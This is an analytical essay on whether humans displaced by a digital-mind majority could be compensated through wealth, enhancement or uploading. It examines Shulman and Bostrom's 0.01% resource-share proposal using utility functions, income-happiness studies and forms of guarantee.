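# Compensating humans with abundance, enhancement or uploading in a world with a digital majority

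## What humans might be offered, and what would make it compensation

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether engineers designed it from scratch or copied it from a human brain. Nobody has shown that any exist yet. If they come to exist in large numbers, they may get far more out of land, energy and money than humans do, and humans may come under pressure to give some of these up. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that humans could still do very well, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich that 0.01% of its resources might be nearly as good for humans as all of them. Besides money, humans might be offered much longer lives, minds far more capable than anyone has now, or a new existence as digital minds. It is less clear whether such benefits would compensate the people who lost something, or replace them with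 different beings or with people who have different aims.

Suppose a woman owns a farm in a digital-majority world, where most minds with moral claims are digital. The farm brings in $50,000 a year and would be an excellent site for solar panels and servers. Digital minds hold nearly all the votes, and the parliament they elect passes a law that takes the farm. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would give a digital supermajority this kind of control over property. She can't stop the transfer, but the government wants to treat her fairly, so it offers her $5 million a year for life. She isn't satisfied, so it offers her a radically enhanced mind. When she hesitates over that too, it offers to upload her.

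Enhancement means improving a person's abilities. Moderate enhancement raises abilities to levels within or close to the present human range, so a person might have as good a memory as anyone alive. Radical enhancement raises them far beyond that range, so someone might remember everything in a national library and reason about all of it at once.

Uploading means scanning a person's brain and running a working emulation of it on a computer. The emulation would have the person's memories and temperament, and it could live in a virtual world or control a robot body. Philosophers dispute whether it would be the same person, though Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that uploading can amount to survival. Uploading and enhancement are both in-kind benefits, meaning that the recipient gets a particular good rather than money to spend as she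 likes.

### Why digital minds could have the stronger claim

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from every sacrifice people make for it than those people lose. Nozick used it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build something like it in several different ways.

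The most obvious advantage of digital minds is that they can copy themselves, with all their adult abilities, as fast as someone can supply the hardware. A human baby takes nine months and is born helpless. Digital minds may also need little energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that ratio, the energy that sustains a family of four for a year would sustain 480 digital minds for as long.

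Digital minds could also run faster than human brains. A mind running a thousand times faster would live through a subjective year in just under nine hours. Running faster takes more hardware (at first, roughly twice as much for twice the speed), so the extra years cost money. But a rich digital mind could buy itself thousands of them, which no human can do at any price.

Digital minds might also be able to feel more intense pleasure than humans can. Shulman and Bostrom argue that natural selection favored making our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer could build a digital mind without that imbalance.

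*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises some good objections to this. One is that large numbers don't make any individual mind more efficient, so copying isn't really a route to super-beneficiaries. That seems right, but it does little to help the landowner, because if claims add up, a million ordinary claims outweigh hers just as surely as one enormous claim does. Another objection is that the most intense possible pleasure may not vary from one mind to another. The case against her doesn't depend on such variation either, since numbers and low costs would be enough.

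The strongest objection is that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence for those costs beyond the falling price of hardware. Figures in Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) allow a rough check. Shiller adopts an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2024, can do about twice that at its peak while drawing 700 watts, so matching a brain takes at least 350 watts. A human body uses about 100 watts from food, so on this comparison a digital mind currently needs more energy. But Shiller also reports that the energy efficiency of such chips improves by around 40% a year. If that continued, digital minds would match humans in about four years and reach Shulman and Bostrom's ratio in about eighteen. Including the other costs of keeping a human would favour digital minds, though chips also rarely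 run at their peak, so they would need more energy than this estimate assumes. Shulman and Bostrom's claim therefore depends on the trend in efficiency continuing, which is a fairly reasonable assumption.

Even so, a stronger claim to benefit from the farm does not by itself give super-beneficiaries the right to take it. Many moral theories forbid taking one person's possessions because somebody else would enjoy them more. A simple utilitarian would hand over everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful, but most people aren't simple utilitarians. Shulman and Bostrom reply that humans could lose out even if nobody took their possessions, because super-beneficiaries could also have the stronger claim to state aid and scarce natural resources.

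### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to count only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone will have created one by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050.

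Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created no later than 2040 when they estimated what would happen after its creation. Their median estimates were that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years and a trillion within ten.

Caviola and Saad asked participants what share of all digital welfare would come from super-beneficiaries ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was only 7.5%, though the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was zero. Some participants doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon, or would have a commercial reason to. Others doubted that the idea of a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare is meaningful.

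That multiplication matters because the survey counted a mind as a super-beneficiary only if it had more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Shulman and Bostrom define the term by how efficiently a mind turns resources into welfare, so a digital mind with exactly human feelings that lived on a hundredth of a human's budget would meet their definition but not the survey's. The 7.5% figure therefore doesn't measure whether digital minds will make better use of resources than humans. It suggests that if the landowner loses her farm within those ten years, she is more likely to lose it to a large number of digital minds than to a single mind with an enormous capacity for welfare.

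Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. This may not have distorted the timing estimates much. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, whose median estimates of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 were 25–30%. That falls between the 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040 in Caviola and Saad's smaller survey. Other experts seem less confident that conscious AI will come at all. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mostly about consciousness in infants, in which 39% of respondents said that some future AI systems are conscious and 6% said so of current ones. The question had no "don't know" option, so some of the other 61% may have been unsure.

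Shiller counts AI systems as digital minds if they have observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. One method estimates their number by adding up the likely demand for each kind of product, from virtual friends to robot pets. For 2050, the median estimate is 1.34 billion digital minds, the mean is 12.1 billion, and the upper bound is 91.3 billion. About eight billion humans are alive today, so digital minds would outnumber them at the mean but not at the median. A few unlikely scenarios with huge populations raise the mean. Shiller also estimates the population from the supply of computing power, and the optimistic version of that method gives 284 billion by 2050.

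Even that falls well short of the trillion in the survey. One figure is a headcount and the other is a capacity for welfare, assuming the first digital mind arrives by 2040, but the gap is still a fair indication of how little anyone knows. A digital majority by 2050 is a serious possibility, though it doesn't happen on Shiller's median estimate.

Digital minds may also want the farm long before anyone can offer its owner an upload. Caviola and Saad's participants thought brain simulations were the systems most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected machine-learning systems to become capable of it first. Shiller uses "avatars" for replicas that people leave behind when they die, whether uploads or systems trained on their records, and the median number of these in 2050 is zero.

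### Four questions about the farm

According to Goodin's *Theories of compensation* (2010), compensation serves to right what would otherwise be a wrongful injury to persons or their property. Not every loss calls for it. The state owes nothing to the owner of a restaurant that it closes because unsanitary conditions endanger customers. Other acts are wrong even if the victim is paid. Compensation makes an act permissible only in the cases between these, where the act would be wrong without it. The farm differs from the restaurant, though the digital majority might like to class them together. The landowner endangers nobody by growing wheat on land that others could use better, so if the government may take her farm at all, it has to pay.

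Whether a benefit compensates for a loss depends on who suffered the loss (the claimant), what she lost, the baseline for measuring her loss and recovery, and whose standard determines whether the benefit makes up for the loss. Even a very generous offer can fail on any of these four points. A benefit fully compensates the claimant if it leaves her no worse off than at the baseline.

If the government pays the $5 million a year into a fund for the future of humanity, humanity benefits but the landowner gets nothing. Goodin mentions a school of economists who judged policies by whether the winners *could* compensate the losers, and a policy can pass that test even if nobody pays the landowner. Uploading also raises the question of who gets compensated, because if the emulation isn't the landowner, the government has taken one person's farm and given a wonderful life to someone else. The question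 applies to AI systems too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation to AI systems that it restricts for public safety, and that developers could save copies of these systems so as to benefit them later. Whether this would compensate the restricted system depends on whether the saved copy is the same claimant.

The money replaces the farm's income a hundred times over. But if the farm was also her home and her life's work, and gave her the right to decide what happened on that land, the money may not make up for those losses. With enough money, she might make up for the loss in different ways, by buying another farm and carrying on as before, or by taking up a different life that suits her just as well.

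The same payment can be a gain or a loss, depending on the baseline. Suppose that by the time the law passes, digital minds would pay $20 million a year to rent the site. A payment of $5 million a year is then a hundredfold gain on what she had before they arrived, but $15 million a year less than she would have had if parliament had left her alone. The government can answer that the digital minds created the extra value and she did nothing to earn it. This has some force, but it applies equally to every landowner who got to keep a farm and collect the rent. If those landowners can have the windfall, the government needs a reason to deny it to her.

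Whether a farmer has been compensated for losing her farm also depends on how well-being is measured. Officials who think that well-being is pleasure could settle the debt by altering her brain so that she takes intense delight in whatever is in front of her. By their measure, she would be much better off. She might object beforehand that she wants the farm, and that the change would only stop her minding its loss. Afterwards she may well agree with the officials, and it isn't obvious how much that agreement should count. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to the human psyche risk destroying personal identity or other features of human nature that people value.

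### Gifts, bargains and fair shares

An offer that fails as compensation may still be a gift worth having. Suppose the government pays $5 million a year to every human, including the landowner's neighbour, who still has his farm. Before the law passed, the two were equally well off. Now they get the same income from the state, and only he has a farm. The payment has made her rich, but it doesn't compensate her for losing her land, because she would have received the money even if she had kept it. Any scheme that pays all humans the same amount has this problem, because some will have lost far more than others.

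In a bargain, she can refuse. If she freely sells the farm at a price she likes, nobody has injured her, so there is no need to ask whether the price restores her to some baseline. Her protection is that she can walk away. This is a weak protection for humans in general, because what each side gets from a bargain depends on what it can do without the other, and a digital majority may not need much from humans. Shulman and Bostrom say that settling claims by bargaining power comes perilously close to "might makes right". Compensation is for cases where she could not refuse, and what she is owed doesn't shrink as her bargaining position weakens.

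Fair division applies to things that nobody owned. If digital minds and humans divide up the asteroids, no human has lost an asteroid, so there are rival claims to a share but no loss to compensate. Numbers, need and efficiency all seem relevant to who should get a larger share, and digital minds are likely to have the stronger claim on each. These are much weaker grounds for refusing to compensate a landowner whose land was taken, just as having a large family doesn't reduce what a thief owes his victim.

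Much of the wealth that could make a digital economy enormous lies beyond the Earth, and nobody owns it today. Losing property on Earth, such as farms, would not by itself give humans a claim to that wealth. They will need another argument for a share, and a very large number of digital minds will want shares too.

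## The case that a small share of a vast economy is enough

Shulman and Bostrom have an argument for a human share that doesn't depend on humans having owned or lost anything. They compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being from resources than humans do. Policy A gives everything to humans, B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian likes B best but considers C about 99.99% as good, because taking 0.01% of super-beneficiaries' resources reduces their well-being by about 0.01%. Most humans would presumably prefer A, but Shulman and Bostrom say that C may be "90+%"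 as desirable from an ordinary human perspective, since digital minds would make the economy many orders of magnitude larger than it is now.

The utilitarian figure is hard to fault as a percentage, but the sacrifice is large in absolute terms. Suppose all the resources together could support 10^15 digital minds. The share that keeps about eight billion humans in luxury under C could then support 100 billion digital minds instead. A strict utilitarian would call that a terrible waste, and would need a reason from outside utilitarianism to accept C.

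Shulman and Bostrom give four brief reasons to favour C. First, the utilitarian might be wrong about ethics, and C would spare humanity if she is wrong while giving up little of what she values if she is right. Second, other people hold other moral views, and a pluralist society should give those views some weight. The third reason is game-theoretic: two sides that could ruin each other by fighting over everything can both gain by settling. The fourth is realpolitik. Humans will probably hold most of the power at first and digital minds may hold it later, so neither side can count on getting its favourite policy and keeping it. These reasons are strongest in advance, while nobody knows which side will prevail, so Shulman and Bostrom want to make C more likely and both A and B less likely.

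### How much growth it takes

The human share is one ten-thousandth of the total. If the number of humans stays the same, that share will equal everything the world produces today once output has grown 10,000-fold. At 3% growth a year, close to the recent rate, this would take about 310 years. If digital workers could double output every year, it would take a little over 13 years.

That still wouldn't satisfy the landowner. World output today is about $14,000 a head, so an equal split of the human share would pay her $14,000 a year, compared with the $50,000 her farm was bringing in. Output has to grow about 36,000-fold before her portion matches the farm's income, and about 3.6 million-fold before 0.01% can pay every human the $5 million a year that the government offered her. An economy that doubled every year would go from 10,000-fold to 3.6 million-fold growth in less than nine years.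 A larger human population would need proportionately more growth.

The economy wouldn't have to be astronomically large for 0.01% of it to give humans more than they have now. The claim that this share would make them 90% as well off as having everything is much bolder.

### Whether 0.01% could be 90% as good as everything

In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they get from a huge economy to this figure. He presumes they rely on diminishing marginal utility, meaning that extra money does less for people the more they already have. Of his other ten criticisms, six are about whether digital minds would really use resources so efficiently, which matters for how good B is but not for whether 0.01% is enough for humans. Two concern the ethics of creating super-beneficiaries and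 of giving away one's own possessions. The last two, about discrimination, affect whether a digital majority could fairly object to C.

Mathers's guess about marginal utility must be right, but it matters how fast that utility diminishes. Let c be one human's consumption, in multiples of the level at which life is neutral (no better or worse than not existing). Let X be c under A, where humans have everything. If the total is the same under C, each human consumes X/10,000.

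Economists often assume that well-being u rises with the logarithm of consumption, u = ln c, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. C is then at least 90% as good as A when

ln X − ln 10,000 ≥ 0.9 ln X

which simplifies to ln X ≥ 10 ln 10,000, or X ≥ 10^40.

Humans could not reach this number even by owning every star in the observable universe, unless they also learned to get far more out of each unit of energy. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10^13 times as much energy as humanity uses, and the observable universe has something like 2 × 10^23 stars. If each shone as brightly as the Sun, together they would supply roughly 4 × 10^36 times today's energy. That is hundreds of times too little, even if people today already consume ten times the neutral amount. Counting only the gains over today's standard of living raises the requirement to 10^40 times today's consumption.

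The answer is very different if well-being has an upper limit. Suppose u = 1 − 1/c, which is also zero at the neutral level but never exceeds 1, however much a person consumes. C is then 90% as good as A once X reaches about 10^5. At that point, each human under C consumes ten times the neutral amount and has a well-being of 0.9, and consuming 10,000 times as much would add only about 0.1.

The table gives C's value to humans as a percentage of A's.

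| X (consumption under A) | Consumption under C | C as % of A, if u = ln c | C as % of A, if u = 1 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 10 | 20% | 90% |
| 10^8 | 10^4 | 50% | 99.99% |
| 10^12 | 10^8 | 67% | almost 100% |
| 10^20 | 10^16 | 80% | almost 100% |
| 10^40 | 10^36 | 90% | almost 100% |

Both formulas are guesses, but they show that the 90% claim holds only if, at any realistic size of economy, human well-being has a ceiling, or something close to one, and a 0.01% share is enough to bring people near it.

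This is a problem for anyone who also wants to use abundance as compensation. Suppose $50,000 a year is ten times the neutral level. On the curve with a ceiling, the landowner already has a well-being of 0.9, and $5 million a year would raise it only to 0.999. Since more money would barely improve her life, it could hardly make up for losing other things, such as her work or her say over the land. On the logarithmic curve, $5 million would triple her well-being, but a 0.01% share would then be nowhere near as good as the whole.

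Well-being might instead rise steeply with income up to several million dollars a year and level off soon afterwards. Then $5 million would be a large gain for her, and 10,000 times as much would add little. This view is coherent and would allow both claims to be true, but it needs some evidence that well-being levels off at around that income.

### What studies of income and happiness find

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. That would be a bend, but such an early one that $5 million would be worth little more to the landowner than $75,000.

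Later work has mostly contradicted it. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults. An app asked them at random moments how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Kahneman and Deaton's respondents had answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and even in the poorest group over 70% of answers were at the maximum, which left little room for the rich to score higher. Killingsworth found that happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with almost the same slope up to $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110). Overall life satisfaction rose in the same way.

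In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together and found a plateau only among the least happy 20% of people. Knowledge at Wharton, an outlet of the business school where Killingsworth works, reports that this group's happiness stops rising at $100,000, while the happiest group's rises faster beyond that point. Even the plateau is open to doubt, because the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 work and didn't estimate it from the new data, as Arslan (2024) points out in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (2025) analysed survey data with algorithms that could fit almost any shape of curve, and the results also tracked the logarithmic form.

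Killingsworth then looked at whether happiness levels off among the very rich. His self-published *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans with two wealthy samples, of 49 and 2,129 people, and found that the wealthy were substantially happier. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), people worth millions or billions rated their satisfaction with life between 5.5 and 6 out of 7. People earning around $100,000 rated theirs about 4.6, and those earning $15,000 to $30,000 rated theirs just above 4.

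Shulman and Bostrom's argument depends on happiness levelling off at high levels of wealth, and nobody has found that it does. On the available evidence, more money goes with more happiness as far up as researchers have looked, and the curve is closer to logarithmic, which makes a 0.01% share of the economy look much worse than a 90% share.

That curve shouldn't be extended very far, though. BNN Bloomberg's figures imply that a tenfold increase in income adds roughly 0.8 of a point. At that rate people would reach 7, the top of the scale, at about $100 million a year. The calculation that gave 10^40 needs the same line to continue for more than thirty further tenfold increases, to a satisfaction of around 30. Since the scale ends at 7, either the line flattens or the scale stops measuring what matters. The surveys also don't show which rating corresponds to a neutral life, and without that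 zero point nobody can use the ratings to say that one life is 90% as good as another.

These are also comparisons between richer and poorer people in one society, and money may not be what makes the richer ones happier. The correlation between income and happiness in Killingsworth's data was small (0.09 for momentary happiness). People's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of that link, and an income that a digital parliament pays and could stop paying may not give people much sense of control.

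Part of the benefit of a higher income may come from being richer than other people. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, used Gallup surveys of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Within a single country, income and income rank are so closely correlated (0.97 on average) that their effects are hard to separate. Pooling countries of very different wealth lowered the correlation to 0.50. When the analysis included both, moving from the bottom of a country's income ranking to the top was associated with a life rating 0.97 points higher on a ten-point scale, while absolute income had no statistically significant effect.

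If rank were all that mattered, C would be as good as A, because making every human 10,000 times richer changes nobody's rank among humans. But for the same reason, abundance for everyone would compensate nobody. Richard Easterlin noticed something similar long ago. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026) recounts that life satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend despite decades of growth.

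However, the rank result is less robust than it looks. Absolute income became significant again when Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues left out national conditions such as health spending, which are among the things rich countries buy. Rank stopped mattering when they adjusted incomes for household size. Rank probably explains some of the effect of income, and the surveys probably exaggerate what a general rise in wealth would do.

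None of these people could buy a longer youth or a faster mind, either. Mathers notes that Bostrom himself, in an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste", doubted that extra resources would stop mattering so soon, because a very advanced society might invent new and expensive ways for humans to live extremely well. Uploading is an obvious example, because once the landowner runs on a computer, she can buy extra subjective years at a nearly constant price until the hardware approaches its limits. If well-being is proportional to resources, C is only 0.01% as good as A. The more the government can offer humans by uploading them, the less plausible it is that a small share is enough for them.

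### When the total is not the same

The utility calculations assume that A and C divide equal totals, which may well be false. Under A, humans own everything and digital minds own nothing, so digital minds may have little reason to work hard, or humans may decide not to create many of them. If C's economy were 10,000 times larger than A's, humans would have the same amount under both.

Smaller differences also greatly reduce the requirement. If the total under C is r times the total under A, the logarithmic condition becomes X ≥ (10,000/r)^10. The required X falls from 10^40 to 10^30 if the economy is ten times larger under C, and to 10^20 if it is a hundred times larger. If it is a thousand times larger, the requirement is 10^10, which is demanding but no longer absurd.

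C's economy could also be the smaller one. Under A, humans might run the economy with machines that have no experiences and want nothing, and reinvest most of the proceeds. The super-beneficiaries of policy C might prefer to spend theirs on enjoying life. If that made C's economy a tenth as large as A's, the requirement would rise to 10^50. It is hard to say which economy is more likely to be larger, so C's defenders can't assume that it would be C's. In the long run, the size of the economy may depend mostly on how much matter and energy is within reach, which is the same under either policy.

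Most of the case for C doesn't depend on the 90% figure. Suppose that B leaves humans with nothing and that C is only half as good for them as A, as on the logarithmic curve when X is 10^8. Humans should still prefer C to a gamble between A and B unless their chance of getting A is better than even. Their chance is unlikely to be that good against a digital majority that controls parliament and understands the technology better than they do. This argument for C rests on the weakness of the human position, so people can have good reason to accept C even if it leaves them much worse off than A would.

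### Whether the digital majority could call it discrimination

A digital mind might ask why humans should have 0.01% of all resources. Whether it has a grievance depends partly on how many digital minds there are. With eight billion humans, 0.01% is an equal share per head if there are about 80 trillion digital minds. Shiller's mean estimate for 2050 was only 12.1 billion. Humans would then be about 40% of the population with 0.01% of the resources, and the complaint of discrimination would come from them. With 10^15 digital minds, each human would have more than 12 times as much as each digital mind, and would probably benefit less from it.

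Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They suggest that any arrangement should conform to principles like two that Bostrom proposed earlier with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they run on, such as neurons or silicon. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination holds the same for two beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Under these principles, humans can't claim a higher moral status merely because they are made of flesh or were conceived rather than designed.

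The principles require less than their names suggest. Mathers points out that someone who thinks only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the substrate principle and still give digital minds nothing, because on that view no machine would have the same experience as a human. Bostrom and Shulman themselves mention possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Ann Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's moral status, as they do for pets and human babies, and Shelly Kagan holds that moral status can depend on what a being might easily have been.

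Equal moral status doesn't require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a life-saving treatment that should perhaps go to a younger patient, who has more to gain from it. They also mention promises as a reason for unequal treatment. If humans gave up power on condition that they kept 0.01%, digital minds would have a reason to honour the agreement that didn't depend on humans being superior. Digital minds created later might inherit the agreement without having made it, as people today inherit treaties they didn't sign.

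Mathers also suggests that humans should get more because they need more. Shulman and Bostrom worry that an equal basic income would be less than a human can live on, and that dividing the money to benefit everyone equally would buy a digital mind a year of life sooner than it would buy a human a day. Mathers replies that many countries pay disability benefits only to disabled people, and few regard this as unfair to everyone else. By the same reasoning, humans could get a higher basic income because their bodies are expensive to run. This is a good argument for paying humans enough to live on, but it supports C much less, because C is supposed to make humans enormously rich and no one needs $5 million a year.

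Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such arrangements by asking whether people would accept them in a comparable case without digital minds. If parents could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, most societies would limit how many babies they made, so limits on copying digital minds needn't be discriminatory. To assess the human share, they compare humans with minorities that are expensive to support and that most people think it acceptable to protect, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

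These examples support different conclusions. Elderly and disabled people get help because they need it, and most of the taxpayers who fund it expect to be old one day, whereas digital minds won't grow old. People protect rhinos without making them rich. The Royal Family is the closest comparison. Its official grant for 2025–26, which excludes security, was £132 million, or about 0.01% of British government spending. Britons evidently tolerate a hereditary privilege that costs them so little. But many of them think it unjust because it depends on how somebody came into existence, and Parliament could abolish it. The comparison makes it plausible that a digital majority would tolerate C, but it doesn't explain why that majority would owe humans anything.

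Hong (2024) tries to supply the missing reason in *Group prioritarianism*. He argues that most theories on which only well-being matters favour replacing humans. If swapping one happy human for ten far happier super-beneficiaries improves the world, so does the next swap, and so on until no humans are left. To avoid this conclusion, he proposes that well-being counts for less the more of it a being's *group* already has. The goodness of the world is then g(human well-being) + g(super-beneficiary well-being), where g rises more and more slowly.

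If g is the square root function and super-beneficiaries are k times as efficient as humans, the best share for humans is 1/(k + 1). Hong notes that with k = 10,000 this is about 0.01%, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's figure. On this view, the share is not a concession to human power, and digital minds could accept it without treating humans as superior.

But the agreement is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. If super-beneficiaries were a million times as efficient, the same formula would give humans about 0.0001%. If g is a logarithm, humans get half of everything, whatever k is. The human share also depends on how one counts groups. Shulman and Bostrom say that some digital minds may differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat. If digital minds were counted as 99 groups, the logarithm would give humans 1%.

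Hong also admits that his theory can have an unpleasant implication. If a few royals are extremely rich and an astronomically large population has lives barely worth living, the theory can imply that adding one more moderately contented royal is better than doubling the well-being of everyone who isn't royal. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition could push digital workers' wages down to the cost of running them. If that happened, the humans under C would be in the royals' position, and the digital majority would have a very strong case against them.

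Engineers might prevent the complaint by designing digital minds that approve of the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom think such approval would strengthen the case for C. They recognise that people would object to parents who engineered their children's values this way, but they see two differences. An engineer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave their children's preferences to nature. A well-designed mind might also approve of the arrangement without inner conflict, while an engineered child could spend her life suppressing other desires.

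These are reasonable replies to the charge that the designer wrongs the mind by shaping it. But the mind's approval still isn't good evidence that the terms are fair, since the designer could have made it approve of A just as easily. Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent may not protect AI systems when someone has engineered that consent. A digital worker on subsistence wages could sincerely endorse the human share and still be getting a bad deal.

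## How a human share could be defined and paid

The 0.01% in policy C illustrates how little a compromise might cost, and it isn't meant as a considered view of what humans should get. Bostrom and Shulman come closer to such a view with three minimum levels, for which they say there could be "plausible but decreasingly strong" cases:

1. Everybody gets access to at least a fantastically good life, with the option of becoming posthuman.
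2. Everybody gets at least one quadrillionth (10^-15) of the resources in the accessible universe, provided that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them.
3. "Incumbent humanity", roughly the people who are already here, controls a significant fraction of all accessible natural resources and wealth, such as 10%, with broad distribution.

They don't make these cases themselves, but we can guess why the cases get weaker. In an astronomically rich economy, giving every human a wonderful life would cost next to nothing, so any moral view that gives humans any weight would support it. Anyone who wants humans to have a fixed fraction of the universe has to think humans are entitled to more than they need. The third level also gives humanity control, whereas under the first, a digital majority could give everyone a fantastically good life and still make all the decisions.

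The second and third levels differ greatly in size. Giving each of the roughly 8.3 billion humans a quadrillionth of all resources would take about 0.0008% of the total. Splitting ten percent equally would give each person about 12,000 quadrillionths. For a sense of scale, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about very rapid technological change, estimates that we could reach about 10 billion galaxies, with around 100 billion stars in each.

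| Guarantee | Share for all humans | Quadrillionths per human | Stars per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quadrillionth each | 0.0008% | 1 | 1 million |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 12 | 12 million |
| 10% for humanity | 10% | 12,000 | 12 billion |

So a quadrillionth, which sounds like a rounding error, is a million stars for every person alive.

The amounts also depend on who counts as humanity. Bostrom and Shulman think past generations should possibly benefit equally, for example by having their wishes carried out. Well over 100 billion people have died, so equal treatment would cut each living person's share of the 10% by more than nine-tenths.

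Future people matter more for the second level, because at most a quadrillion people can each receive a quadrillionth. A human population growing by 1% a year would take almost 1,200 years to reach that number. Digital minds with the same guarantee would reach it in 17 years if they started at 8.3 billion and doubled every year.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Bostrom and Shulman do not specify how humans would receive their share. A government could guarantee humans an income floor, a percentage of output, ownership of capital, or a claim on natural resources.

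An income floor protects people from poverty. Suppose every human were guaranteed at least $50,000 a year, which is what the landowner's farm used to bring in. This would cost about 3.6 times the world's current annual output, but only 0.36% of output once the economy has grown 1,000-fold. If only humans are eligible, the number of digital minds does not affect the cost. But people living only on this income get nothing from further growth, and they can still be priced out of necessities. Digital minds might bid up land and energy while making software and entertainment almost free. An ordinary price index could then fall while bread became unaffordable, so the government would have to tie the floor to the cost of things that human bodies need.

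A human share set as a percentage of output rises automatically with the economy, but somebody has to measure output and collect the money every year, which may be harder than it sounds. According to TechRadar's *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich*, Ellison wants governments to tax the value that robots add instead of human labour, and to pay everyone a "universal high income" from the proceeds. He gives the example of a house for which labour made up 80% of the cost before robots took over the work. But if competition cuts the price of a $500,000 house to $100,000, most of the gain goes to the buyer, and the robots have added little value at market prices for the government to tax. Ellison's scheme raises a lot of money only if the owners of robots can charge well above their costs, or if output grows much faster than prices fall.

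Owning capital protects people whose wages collapse, because profits can rise as wages fall. It also gives them votes in companies, and a parliament that wants the money back has to seize property rather than cut a benefit. But owners can lose their share of the economy without anyone taking anything from them. Suppose humans own 10% of all capital and every owner earns a return of 100% a year. Humans spend their returns, while digital minds reinvest all of theirs. Ten years later humans own about 0.01% of capital. They are no poorer than before, but to keep their 10% they would have had to reinvest all their returns too. Shares in today's companies also give no claim on the companies that digital minds will found later.

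A claim on natural resources keeps its value best as the digital population grows. Digital minds can't make more stars by working harder or copying themselves, and the more of them there are, the more rent they will pay for energy and raw materials. But such a claim is hard to enforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that launching 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output, and that whoever reaches a star first may be able to defend it indefinitely. A legal claim to a star is worth very little once somebody else has settled it. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want states to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space.

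As with policy C, the parties should agree before anyone knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China, each of which should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them.

Any of these guarantees would also have to last. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at their historical rate but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. To minds running a thousand times faster than ours, 40 years would feel like 40,000, several times longer than recorded history. They suggest "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two parties could build one together, but only if each could detect any flaw the other hid in it. Alternatively, the less capable party could design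 the bot and the more capable one could inspect it. Humans would probably be the less capable party, so they would have to build the bot while they could still design a good enough one.

### When every mind gets the same dividend

A guarantee can also fail because too many minds qualify for it. Suppose output grows 1,000-fold, digital minds outnumber humans a million to one, and the government pays out 10% of output as an equal dividend to all minds. The total is 100 times today's world output, but a million times as many minds share it. Each receives a ten-thousandth of today's output per head, or $1.40 a year.

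A digital mind might value the payment, since average output per mind is now only $14, but it wouldn't buy a human lunch. If the government paid the same 10% to humans alone, each would get $1.4 million a year.

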